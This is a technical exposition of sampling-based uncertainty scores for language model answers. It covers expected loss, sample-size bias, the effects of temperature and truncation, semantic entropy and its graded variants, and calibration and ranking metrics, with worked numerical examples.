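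Even when all the sampled responses agree, the model could still give a different answer fairly often. If an answer is fixed before sampling, such as one from an earlier greedy run, and the model disagrees with it at a rate p, the chance that 20 responses all agree with it is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.139, so if all 20 responses match the answer, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 14%. The bound is 26% for ten responses and 3% for a hundred.

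One systematic error comes from comparing a sample with itself. Ten responses form 100 ordered pairs, ten of which pair a response with itself and have zero loss. Dividing by all 100 shrinks the average pairwise loss by a factor of (M − 1)/M, where M is the number of responses, or 0.9 in this case. Without the self-comparisons, the estimate for the bridge rises from 9.3 to 10.3 years. Vashurin and colleagues write out an existing score that divides by M². The shrinkage doesn't affect rankings if every prompt has the same number of samples, but it can change them if one prompt has five samples (a factor of 0.8) and another has fifty (0.98).

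Taking a minimum causes a different downward bias. For an answer fixed in advance, the average loss over the samples, R̂(a), is correct on average. But the minimum goes to whichever answer fits this particular batch best, so

E[min_a R̂(a)] ≤ min_a E[R̂(a)] = R(â)

Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, so that the true minimum under right-or-wrong loss is 0.5. In any sample of five responses, one answer has a majority, so the estimated minimum is too low, averaging 0.31. The average rises to 0.38 with ten responses, 0.41 with twenty and 0.46 with a hundred.

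Wang and Holmes suggest drawing the candidate answers separately from the responses used to estimate their losses. In a translation experiment, they averaged the losses over 35 responses and used 5 others as candidates. Separate candidates avoid self-comparisons, but the smallest of five noisy averages still tends to be too low. An unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's loss requires another batch of responses that was not used to choose it.

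Searching only among the sampled responses pushes the estimate up, because the best answer may not be one of them. With the three contradictory oceans, the best sampled response had an expected Hamming distance of 4/3, compared with 1 for the empty set. At least one sampled response has an expected loss no higher than the average pairwise loss on the batch, so by the inequality, the best sampled response has at most twice the lowest possible expected loss under a true distance. The ratio can come close to two. If ten responses name ten different oceans or seas, each has an expected loss of 1.8, while the empty set still has 1. The upward and downward biases may partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

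Restricting the candidates also reduces accuracy, as it did for the sets in MAQA. On the news summaries of Tomov and colleagues, the best graph sampled from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had an average Hamming distance of 1.93 from the reference, compared with 1.60 for the assembled graph.

### How many samples are enough

*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the answer with the smallest estimated loss approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. This rate holds even though the number of possible texts is vastly larger than n. The theorem doesn't establish how large the error is to begin with, so choosing n requires experiments.

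The most detailed experiments concern semantic entropy. Since entropy is the minimum expected loss for someone who reports probabilities, its estimate has the same downward bias as other estimated minimums. *Discrete* semantic entropy, which uses only the share of responses in each group, does not account for meanings that the sample missed. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* measured the effect on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. The true entropy is unknown, so the study used an estimate from 100 responses in its place. Discrete semantic entropy was too low on average at the usual sample sizes. With ten responses, its mean squared error ranged from 0.09, for Gemma 3 on questions that come with supporting text, to 2.04, for Mistral on biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers.

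A simple model shows why ten responses are too few. Suppose a question has five possible meanings whose probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The rarest has a probability of 0.088, and ten responses miss it 40% of the time.

The study's remedy comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. For the first bridge, only 1982 appears once, so the estimated chance of a new year is 1/10. The Chao–Shen correction multiplies the observed shares by the remaining 0.9, then divides each term of the entropy by the probability that a sample of this size would include that answer. This raises the first bridge's entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. The study's own version replaces the Good–Turing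 estimate with one that also uses entailment scores, and it had the lowest error for every model and set of questions. On the biomedical questions, it reduced the error for Mistral from 2.04 to 0.73.

The corrected entropy also identified wrong responses better than the uncorrected one, though an estimate of the number of possible meanings did at least as well on its own. The correction can also overestimate the entropy. On three questions, Gemma 3 almost always gave the same answer, but a very rare alternative appeared among the first ten responses, and the corrected entropy was about ten times too high. The study took the grouping of responses as given. If an entailment model wrongly splits one meaning into several groups, the correction can add to the error. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another small-sample correction, based on the total probability of the answers not yet seen.

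How much unseen answers matter depends on the loss. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and forty others with probability 0.01 each. A typical batch of ten contains the common answer six times and four different rare ones. Under right-or-wrong loss, the estimated risk of the common answer is 0.4, which is correct because every other answer has the same loss. The entropy of the batch is 1.23, but the true entropy is 2.15. Estimating how often the model departs from its usual answer can therefore require fewer samples than estimating the entropy. Under absolute error, unseen answers can change the estimated risk substantially if one of them is far from the rest.

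Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides by log k, where k is the number of samples, to make scores from different sample sizes comparable. Every score then falls between 0 and 1, but a model that always splits evenly between two answers scores 0.30 with ten responses and 0.15 with a hundred, even though it is equally uncertain in both cases. Using the same number of samples for every prompt is safer.

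Longer outputs can need many more samples. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for 175 problems and grouped the programs by what they compute. The average entropy rose from 1.22 with 5 programs per problem to 2.23 with 30, and its growth didn't slow markedly until then.

Ranking prompts by risk takes fewer samples than estimating the risks themselves, since a bias that affects all prompts similarly leaves their order unchanged. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of responses from 5 to 25 for a Llama model answering short factual questions. AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, hardly changed. Calibration improved with more responses, but the gains began to level off around ten.

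Tomov and colleagues ran a similar test on questions with several answers. The set assembled from M sampled responses came closer to the reference answer as M grew, and even a few samples beat beam search, a search for probable outputs. The uncertainty score for the beam-search answer predicted errors better with each increase in M. The score for the assembled answer performed fairly stably, because a larger sample changes both the answer and the score. Ten to twenty responses therefore look like a reasonable starting point for ranking short answers, but they are a poor basis for claims about rare, serious errors.

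Users can also vary the number of responses, M, between prompts. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy and draws responses until the estimate is precise enough, so easy prompts need fewer responses. With the simple averages described above, however, varying M would again mean comparing scores with different biases.

### Temperature and truncation

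More samples give a better estimate of the response distribution, but the sampling settings determine which distribution that is. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives the formula for temperature. If the model assigns a raw score l_i to token i, then at temperature T the token's probability is

p_i(T) = exp(l_i / T) / Σ_m exp(l_m / T)

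Sampling at temperature T is the same as raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. As T grows, the probabilities of all tokens approach the same value. The apparent uncertainty of the same model can therefore range from zero to the maximum, depending on T.

Many systems also truncate the distribution by discarding improbable tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the probability of a whole response under truncation as the product of the truncated token probabilities, so a response has probability zero if any of its tokens is discarded.

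The table shows these rules applied to the first bridge, assuming the three years differ in a single token whose probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Settings | 1932 | 1933 | 1982 | Minimum risk, right-or-wrong | Minimum risk, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.3 years |
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 5.3 years |
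| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 9.9 years |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 years |

Truncation barely changes the risk under right-or-wrong loss, but it cuts the risk under absolute error by a factor of 16 because it removes the rare answer that caused most of the loss. Estimating the risk from truncated samples is therefore a bad idea for anyone who cares about rare, large errors.

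The order in which the software applies temperature and truncation also matters, as *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains for top-p. If the software applies temperature 2 first, the two leading years have a combined probability of only 0.81, so top-p keeps all three years and the risk is 9.9 years. If it truncates first, top-p removes 1982 and the risk is 0.41 years. The order doesn't matter for top-k, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

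The best sampling settings depend on whether the response distribution is used as the source of the answers users see or as a belief about the right answer. For the first use, the samples should come from the deployed system's settings, which is why Tomov and colleagues kept each model's defaults. The guarantee that a high minimum risk implies a high average error also applies only to responses generated with the same settings as the samples. For the second use, the best temperature is the one at which predicted losses match observed losses, and it may differ from the deployed system's temperature. The semantic alphabet study separated the two uses by sampling at temperature 1.0 to measure uncertainty and at 0.1 to get the answer it graded.

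Experiments disagree on the best temperature for measuring uncertainty. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) tested semantic entropy with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and one measure of its performance rose from 0.55 at temperature 0.3 to 0.70 at 1.0 and 0.77 at 1.4. *HACK* (2025) likewise found that Mistral models gave more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at 1. Lamb and colleagues, however, got better results at a lower temperature when they used semantic entropy to predict errors in the greedy answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.833 on trivia questions and from 0.590 to 0.653 on questions about a supplied passage.

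*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the benefit of higher temperatures. On easy and medium competition mathematics problems, raising the temperature increased the token-level entropy of a small Qwen model's incorrect solutions much faster than that of its correct ones, which made the two easier to tell apart. On hard problems, correct solutions did not reliably have low entropy. The effect of temperature can also be erratic. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) used samples to check whether uncertainty fell at every step of a model's reasoning. Reasoning that passed this check was more accurate by 23, 17, 22 and 14 percentage points at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.

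Lamb and colleagues fit the temperature to questions with known answers instead of choosing it by convention. They use the single temperature that makes the reference answers most probable. For the Qwen model, this raised AUROC to 0.849 on trivia and 0.707 on the passage questions, higher than with either of the usual settings. It also worked better overall than more elaborate methods that adjust each token separately. All of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and short answers that are either right or wrong. The fitting method needs access to token probabilities. A user without them can try several temperatures on questions with known answers and keep the one whose predicted losses are closest to the actual losses.

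The server and its software can distort the estimate even when the sampling settings are well chosen. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* notes that the token probabilities a server returns may describe the model's original distribution even when the server sampled at another temperature. Weighting responses by those probabilities may then mix two distributions. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* cites a comparison of five programs for running language models, in which the choice of program changed three models' benchmark scores even under greedy decoding. Scoring a few dozen old prompts again after moving a model to a different server can therefore show whether the expected losses have shifted.

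## How expected loss relates to semantic entropy and other sampling-based scores

Expected loss is one of many uncertainty scores that can be computed from a batch of sampled responses. Nearly all the others compare the responses with one another and combine the comparisons into one number. The best known of these is semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed further. If such a score can be written as an expected loss, doing so shows which decision it suits.

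### Semantic entropy step by step

1. Sample M responses to the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used ten for single-sentence answers, at temperature 1.
2. Group the responses by meaning. Two responses belong together if an entailment model finds that each implies the other in the context of the question. The procedure compares each new response with only one member of each existing group, on the assumption that all members of a group mean the same.
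3. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives a probability p(c) for each meaning c.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the model had said "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", the entropy would stay at 0.94 after grouping, because all three answers would have different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues also labelled 300 generated answers by hand to check the entailment model that does the grouping. It was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

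The third step has several versions. The discrete version uses the share of sampled responses in each group, so it needs no token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well as their main version. The main version replaces the probability of each response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that length alone doesn't make a response's probability tiny. A one-token answer with probability 0.5 and a two-token answer with probability 0.25 (0.5 for each token) then get equal weight, even though the model gives the first answer twice as often. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. It yields the entropy of a distribution other than the response distribution, so the comparisons below use the discrete version.

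The formula in the fourth step also changed between the two papers. The 2023 estimator averages −log p(c) over the groups with equal weight, while the 2024 estimator weights each group by its probability. For the groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the first gives 1.20 and the second gives 0.33. Comparing published values therefore requires checking which formula the code uses.

Longer texts need extra steps because a model that rewrites a paragraph may simply mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write 21 short biographies and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the questions. If more than half of the answers to a question were refusals such as "unknown", they set the uncertainty to its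 maximum. Without this rule, matching refusals would form one group and make the entropy low.

### The decision that each score serves

Since entropy is the minimum expected loss under logarithmic loss, semantic entropy is the smallest expected loss possible from reporting a probability for each meaning. Suppose the responses fall into three groups by meaning, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Reporting those shares gives a loss of 0.51 if the largest group is right and 1.61 if either of the others is. The expected loss is therefore 0.95, which is the semantic entropy. Reporting one third for each meaning always gives a loss of 1.10.

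Most users get a single answer instead of a set of probabilities. The table compares this three-way split with an even split between two meanings and applies right-or-wrong loss to the same groups.

| Score | What the system reports | Shares 0.5, 0.5 | Shares 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum right-or-wrong risk | The most frequent answer | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average pairwise right-or-wrong loss | One random response | 0.50 | 0.56 |
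| Semantic entropy | A probability for every meaning | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Number of groups | A list of every possible answer | 2 | 3 |

If the system shows the most frequent answer, the even split is more uncertain, because half of the samples disagree with the answer shown, compared with 40% for the three-way split. A user who has time to check only one answer should check the one from the even split. If the system shows a random response, the three-way split is more uncertain, because the response may come from one of the small groups. Semantic entropy also ranks the three-way split as more uncertain. That ranking suits a program that passes the probabilities on, such as a diagnostic tool that will update them with test results.

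People who report probabilities can also avoid entropy by using the Brier loss, which adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome (1 for the right meaning and 0 for the others). The smallest expected Brier loss is 1 − Σ p(c)², which equals the average pairwise loss in the table. The Brier loss never exceeds 2, whereas logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability reported for the right meaning approaches zero.

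The number of groups, which Kuhn and colleagues also tried as a score, is a minimum expected loss too. The task is to list every possible answer, and the loss is 1 for each answer on the list, or infinite if the right one is missing.

With only two groups, the first three scores in the table always rank questions in the same order, because each rises as the larger share falls towards one half. Their rankings can differ when the minority responses spread over several meanings. The earlier model with one common answer and forty rare ones had a right-or-wrong risk of 0.4 and an entropy of 2.15. If a single answer had the combined probability of the forty, the risk would stay the same but the entropy would fall to 0.67. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret, because it is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. It is 8.6 with the forty rare answers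 and 2.0 with the single alternative.

When a system shows only the most frequent answer, the spread among the other answers does not affect how often the samples contradict that answer. The spread may still help predict errors if models scatter their answers mainly when they lack the relevant knowledge, but experiments would be needed to test this.

### What entropy omits

Suppose a model's responses split evenly between 10 and 11 on one question and between 10 and 1000 on another. Both questions have a semantic entropy of 0.69, and both have a minimum risk of 0.5 if answers are scored only as right or wrong. If the loss is absolute error, any answer between the two sampled values is off by half the gap on average, so the minimum risk is 0.5 for the first question and 495 for the second. This difference matters if the numbers are drug doses in milligrams, because the larger disagreement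 may be lethal while the smaller one may be harmless.

Tomov and colleagues observed the same effect when they asked models to state a probability for each possible answer to a question. The minimum risk could be low even when the entropy over the models' responses was high. For example, a model might put the chance of rain at 80% in half its responses and at 79% in the other half. The entropy over these two responses is 0.69, but the minimum risk is below 0.0001 with the loss they used, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the extra logarithmic loss from reporting one distribution when another is right.

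All-or-nothing grouping causes more trouble as responses get longer. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 answered common test questions in 4.1 and 4.9 words on average, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2. On one set of questions, the length of Llama 3.1's answers had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of groups. Once every response forms its own group, semantic entropy and the right-or-wrong risk are both at their maximum, whether the responses are close paraphrases or have nothing in common. No other function of the group shares could distinguish these two cases either, but a graded loss would, because it keeps the differences between responses that grouping discards.

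### Average similarity

Several scores replace the groups with a table of similarities between every pair of responses. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) computes semantic entropy and three graded scores from the same table of entailment probabilities, so a user who has one of them can get the others with little extra computation. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorts such scores by what they compute from the table. Some use average similarities, and others use eigenvalues or eigenvectors, which describe the table's overall structure.

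The degree-matrix score, which Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) proposed in *Generating with Confidence*, belongs to the averages. Let w_ij be the similarity between responses i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over the two directions of comparison. The degree d_i is the sum of w_ij over all j, or the total similarity of response i to the batch. The score is

U = (1/M²) · Σ_i (M − d_i) = (1/M²) · Σ_i Σ_j (1 − w_ij)

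If the loss is 1 − w_ij, this equals the average pairwise loss, including the comparisons of each response with itself. Lin and colleagues also rate each response by d_i/M, its average similarity to the batch. The expected loss of that response is 1 minus this rating.

Wang and Holmes point out this connection, but note that their similarity is the user's own measure of how good an answer is, so the resulting number has a meaning outside the ranking. Lin and colleagues describe their raw confidence values as hardly interpretable and recommend calibrating them.

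An uncertainty score can depend heavily on how similarity between responses is measured. In an example from Lin and colleagues, they asked a model why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and the ten responses included "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and "because they were". The score was low when similarity was based on the absence of contradiction, since such responses hardly contradict one another, but high when it was based on entailment. Entailment is the better choice here if the score is meant to reflect expected loss, because "a large flock of birds" doesn't help someone when the right answer is poor hygiene, even though the two are logically compatible.

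For embeddings of length 1, the average pairwise loss is 1 − |m|² and the minimum risk is 1 − |m|, where m is the mean embedding. Both fall as |m| rises, so they always rank prompts in the same order. Their values differ, however, so a threshold chosen for one does not suit the other. With |m| = 0.8, for example, the average pairwise loss is 0.36 and the minimum risk is 0.20.

### Scores based on eigenvalues

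Lin and colleagues also designed a continuous version of the number of groups, computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities between responses. The score was slightly above 2 for ten responses to a question about which band two members of Pink Floyd belonged to, and almost 6 for ten more varied responses about the cause of a singer's death. If the responses fall into clean groups, the score equals the number of groups, regardless of their sizes. A nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split therefore both score 2, although the minimum right-or-wrong risk is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

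*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) criticizes semantic entropy for separating "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as it separates "apple" from "house". The paper's score, kernel language entropy, is the entropy of the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between responses, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. For two responses with similarity s, the diagonal entries are 1/2, the other entries are s/2, and the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

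If "apple" and "house" have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5 and the score is 0.69, the same as the semantic entropy. If "apple" and "granny smith" have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 0.33. The score also equals semantic entropy when the similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, because each group then contributes one non-zero eigenvalue equal to its share of the responses. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping, some matrix gives a score equal to semantic entropy.

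To get the similarities, they use an entailment model to judge every pair of responses in both directions. Each judgment scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the sum of the two scores is the strength of the link between the responses. They then treat the links as paths along which heat spreads from each response for a time t, and the amount of heat that reaches another response determines the similarity. In matrix form, K = exp(−tL), where L is the diagonal matrix of each response's total link strength minus the matrix of link strengths.

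Kernel language entropy depends heavily on t. If two responses are neutral in both directions, their link has strength 1, and after the kernel is scaled, the entropy is 0.69 at t = 0.1, 0.37 at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 3. Nikitin and colleagues choose t either by testing it on questions with known answers or by plotting how the entropy falls as they add links to artificial graphs. The plots help them avoid values at which the entropy collapses too soon.

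Heat also spreads through intermediate responses, which can make contradictory answers look similar. Suppose a model gives the answers "It is safe", "It is unsafe" and "Ask a doctor", and the entailment model classifies the first two as contradictory and each as neutral towards the third. At t = 1, "It is safe" and "It is unsafe" have a similarity of 0.30 after scaling, entirely because "Ask a doctor" links them. With an ordinary loss, a third response cannot change how bad it is to answer "It is safe" when "It is unsafe" is right.

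Kernel language entropy is the minimum expected loss of some decision problem if the similarity between any two answers is fixed in advance. The score is then a concave function of the response shares, so Grünwald and Dawid's general result applies. The decision in that problem, however, is to report a matrix, which no ordinary user does. The result does not cover the heat-based similarities, because they change from batch to batch.

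### The nearest-neighbour score

Nguyen and colleagues avoid both groups and eigenvalues. If f(y_i, y_j) is the similarity between two responses and τ is a positive number that the user sets, their score is

U = −(1/M) · Σ_i log Σ_j exp(f(y_i, y_j) / τ)

When τ is small, the responses most similar to a given response dominate its inner sum. Nguyen and colleagues prefer this to an average because a single unusual response affects it less. They prove that one choice of similarities reproduces discrete semantic entropy exactly.

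When τ is large, exp(f/τ) is close to 1 + f/τ, and the score is approximately −log M minus the average similarity divided by τ. It then ranks prompts in the same order as the degree-matrix score. When τ is close to zero, only responses that are as similar to y_i as y_i is to itself contribute to the term for y_i. The score is then the discrete semantic entropy, up to a constant, with those responses as groups. Changing τ moves the score between average pairwise loss and entropy, which suit different decisions.

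For intermediate values of τ, the score resembles a logarithmic loss with partial credit. The sampled shares serve as the reported probabilities, and probability placed on an answer similar to the right one earns some credit. Reporting the shares does not always minimize expected loss under this rule, so the score can exceed the smallest expected loss possible. Suppose two answers have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and each earns 0.9 of full credit when the other is right. Reporting the shares gives an expected loss of 0.049, while putting all the probability on the more frequent answer gives 0.042.

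How much an unusual response should count also depends on the user. A historian who needs the right decade would want to know that one response gave 1982 for the first bridge. A user who considers such responses noise can cap the loss, which makes that judgment explicit.

### Answers at different levels of detail

Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other, so it separates answers that agree but differ in detail. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that gave both "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a British broadcaster's digital service. The year does not entail the full date, so the two answers went into separate groups and the semantic entropy was misleadingly high.

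Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, give the example of "in the 1920s", which implies "in the early 20th century" but not the reverse. They used an entailment model to look for one-way implications between groups in the answers of eight models. On average, they found at least one for 64% of the questions in a trivia set and 93% in a set based on Wikipedia passages. Some of these may be errors by the entailment model, but the problem is clearly common.

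Dong and colleagues' remedy uses the implications that grouping discards. For each of the most specific answers, they add its own share to the shares of all the more general answers it implies. They then rescale these totals to sum to 1, take the entropy, and multiply it by 1 plus the fraction of pairs of most specific answers that contradict each other.

Suppose that five of ten responses say "1 October 1998", two say "5 October 1998" and three say "1998". The "1998" responses count toward both dates, so the dates get 0.8 and 0.5, which rescale to 0.62 and 0.38, with an entropy of 0.67. Because the dates contradict each other, the score is twice this entropy, or 1.33, compared with a semantic entropy of 1.03. If all seven responses that give a full date had said "1 October 1998", the score would be 0 and the semantic entropy 0.61.

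The score is zero whenever only one most specific answer remains, even if few responses support it. For example, it is zero when nine responses say "in the 1920s" and one says "1926". That is reasonable for someone who needs the decade but misleading for someone who needs the year, because nine of the ten responses don't give a year.

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, under which two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This test groups "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it would also group "1998" with "5 October 1998", so the grouping can depend on the order of the responses. If "1998" comes first among the ten dated responses above, all ten can end up in one group with an entropy of 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first and "1998" second, the groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50.

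A graded similarity fixes only part of the problem. The degree-matrix score averages the two directions of entailment, so it treats a full date and the year alone as roughly half different. Kernel language entropy gives the link between them a weight of 1.5 out of a possible 2. Both values stay the same whether the user needs the full date or only the year.

Expected loss can take this need into account. If the year is enough, the user can map every response to a year before comparing them, and the disagreement disappears. If the full date is useful but not essential, the loss can be asymmetric. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for reporting only the year when a sample gives the full date, and 0.5 for reporting the full date when a sample gives only the year. If six responses give the same full date and four give only the year, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the year and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20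 for the full date, so the year is the better answer. If the first loss rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected loss for the year becomes 0.36, and the full date is better.

An asymmetric loss can still give misleading results, because the method treats every sampled response as a possible right answer, even when one is only a less precise version of another, as "1998" is of "1 October 1998". Suppose a user needs the exact day and sets the loss for omitting it to 1. If nine responses are "1998" and one is the full date, reporting "1998" has an expected loss of only 0.1 because it matches nine of the ten samples, even though it is useless to this user.

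One solution is to give "1998" a loss of 1 even when the sample also says "1998". The full date then becomes the best answer, with an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This high loss reflects how little support the date has. Asking the model for an exact date and allowing "I don't know" as an answer is often simpler.

### When the user cannot state a loss

One advantage of expected loss over the graded scores above, which Wang and Holmes stress, is that there is no t or τ to set and no choice to make between eigenvalues and averages. Expected loss also covers tasks in which meaning is not the main concern. For example, if a user asks a model to rewrite a letter in a formal style, the rewrites may all mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is zero even if half of them are far too casual.

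The practical gain from removing these choices may be modest. Lin and colleagues found that the similarity measure mattered more than which of their three methods condensed the similarities. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* takes the opposite approach to Wang and Holmes by combining several scores into one, because all of them are available from the same table.

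A harder objection is that users may be unable to say what their loss is. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that the right loss can be hard to know, and mentions treating the loss as random as one option. For a given answer, averaging the risk over several possible losses is the same as computing the risk once with the average loss. A user who thinks an error is equally likely to have a loss of 1 or 10 can therefore use 5.5. This does not help a company whose chatbot answers thousands of people if the company doesn't know what they use the answers for.

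Semantic entropy requires only judging whether two answers mean the same thing. It also puts all questions on one scale, whereas a risk measured in years can't be compared with one measured in missing list items without a common unit. But whether two answers mean the same thing depends on what the user needs, as the launch-date example shows. The minimum right-or-wrong risk requires the same judgments as semantic entropy, and entropy itself assumes a particular loss, so not knowing the loss is no reason to prefer entropy. The right-or-wrong risk is the more natural default for a system that shows one short answer, while entropy suits a system that reports probabilities.

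A user who is unsure which loss to use can also score the same samples under two or three plausible losses, without generating new responses. If the losses rank the prompts in nearly the same order, the user can rank by any of them. If a prompt moves a long way, as the one with answers of 10 and 1000 would when switching from right-or-wrong loss to absolute error, the user needs to consider how much the size of an error matters.

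## Testing the score against actual errors

The expected loss depends only on the model's responses, so any mistake in the model's beliefs affects the score. Checking the score requires questions with known answers. For each question, one computes the expected loss, then measures the actual loss by comparing the system's answer with the correct one.

These pairs of numbers allow two tests. The calibration test checks whether predicted losses match actual ones, so that answers with a predicted loss of 0.3 have an average actual loss of 0.3. The ranking test checks whether answers with higher scores tend to be worse. A historian who wants to know how many years an answer may be off needs calibration. An editor who has time to check just the 50 most uncertain of 1,000 answers needs only a good ranking.

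### Measuring calibration and ranking

Wang and Holmes define calibration for any loss. Let s be the predicted loss for a prompt, and let f(s) be the average actual loss over all prompts with that prediction. The calibration error is the average gap between the two:

ECE = E|f(s) − s|

Few prompts have the same score, so researchers sort them into bins by score and compare the average predicted loss with the average actual loss in each bin. With right-or-wrong loss, this is the expected calibration error (ECE) long used for classifiers.

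A reliability diagram plots f(s) against s. The points of a calibrated score lie on the diagonal. Points above it mean that the answers are worse than predicted, so the model is overconfident. (Wang and Holmes put overconfidence below the diagonal, which is correct if s is a similarity but not if it is a loss.)

Zero calibration error is a weaker property than having the right probabilities. A model could correctly predict an average error of 5 years while being wrong about how often it misses by 50. But the measure also ignores differences that the loss ignores, so a model that is wordier than the reference answers can still predict its losses correctly, even though the probabilities it gives to exact strings are badly wrong.

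For ranking, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much the average quality rises as one rejects the most uncertain answers first. Plotting the average quality of the remaining answers against the share rejected gives a curve. If A is the area under that curve, then

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

where the perfect order rejects the worst answers first. A PRR of 0 is no better than rejecting at random, and a negative PRR is worse.

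Suppose there are four groups of 100 answers, and all the answers in a group have the same actual loss. The table compares three scores.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Calibration error | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Score A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Score B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Score C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

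Score A ranks the groups perfectly, but its predictions are only a quarter of the actual losses. Score B is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to check. Score C swaps the two worst groups. Rejecting the group it ranks worst lowers the average loss from 0.5 to 0.467, compared with 0.4 for the perfect order. After two or three rejections, the two orders give the same average loss. The reductions add up to 0.53 for score C and 0.60 for the perfect order, which gives the ratio of 0.89. If we stop after rejecting half of the answers, as some researchers do, the ratio falls to 0.78. PRR values are therefore comparable only if they use the same rejection limit.

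Someone with labelled questions can easily correct score A by finding that the actual loss is four times the prediction and multiplying the score by four. Rescaling can't make score B rank answers, because it gives every answer the same value. This is a reason to care more about ranking when labelled questions are available, and more about calibration when they are not.

### Rank-calibration

PRR depends on how good the answers are as well as on the score, and AUROC requires every answer to be either right or wrong. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a measure meant to avoid both problems. They call a score rank-calibrated if the average quality of the answers falls whenever the score rises. To measure how far a score departs from this ideal, they take each answer and compare the share of answers with a score at least as low with the share whose expected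 quality, given their scores, is at least as high. The rank-calibration error is the average difference between the two shares.

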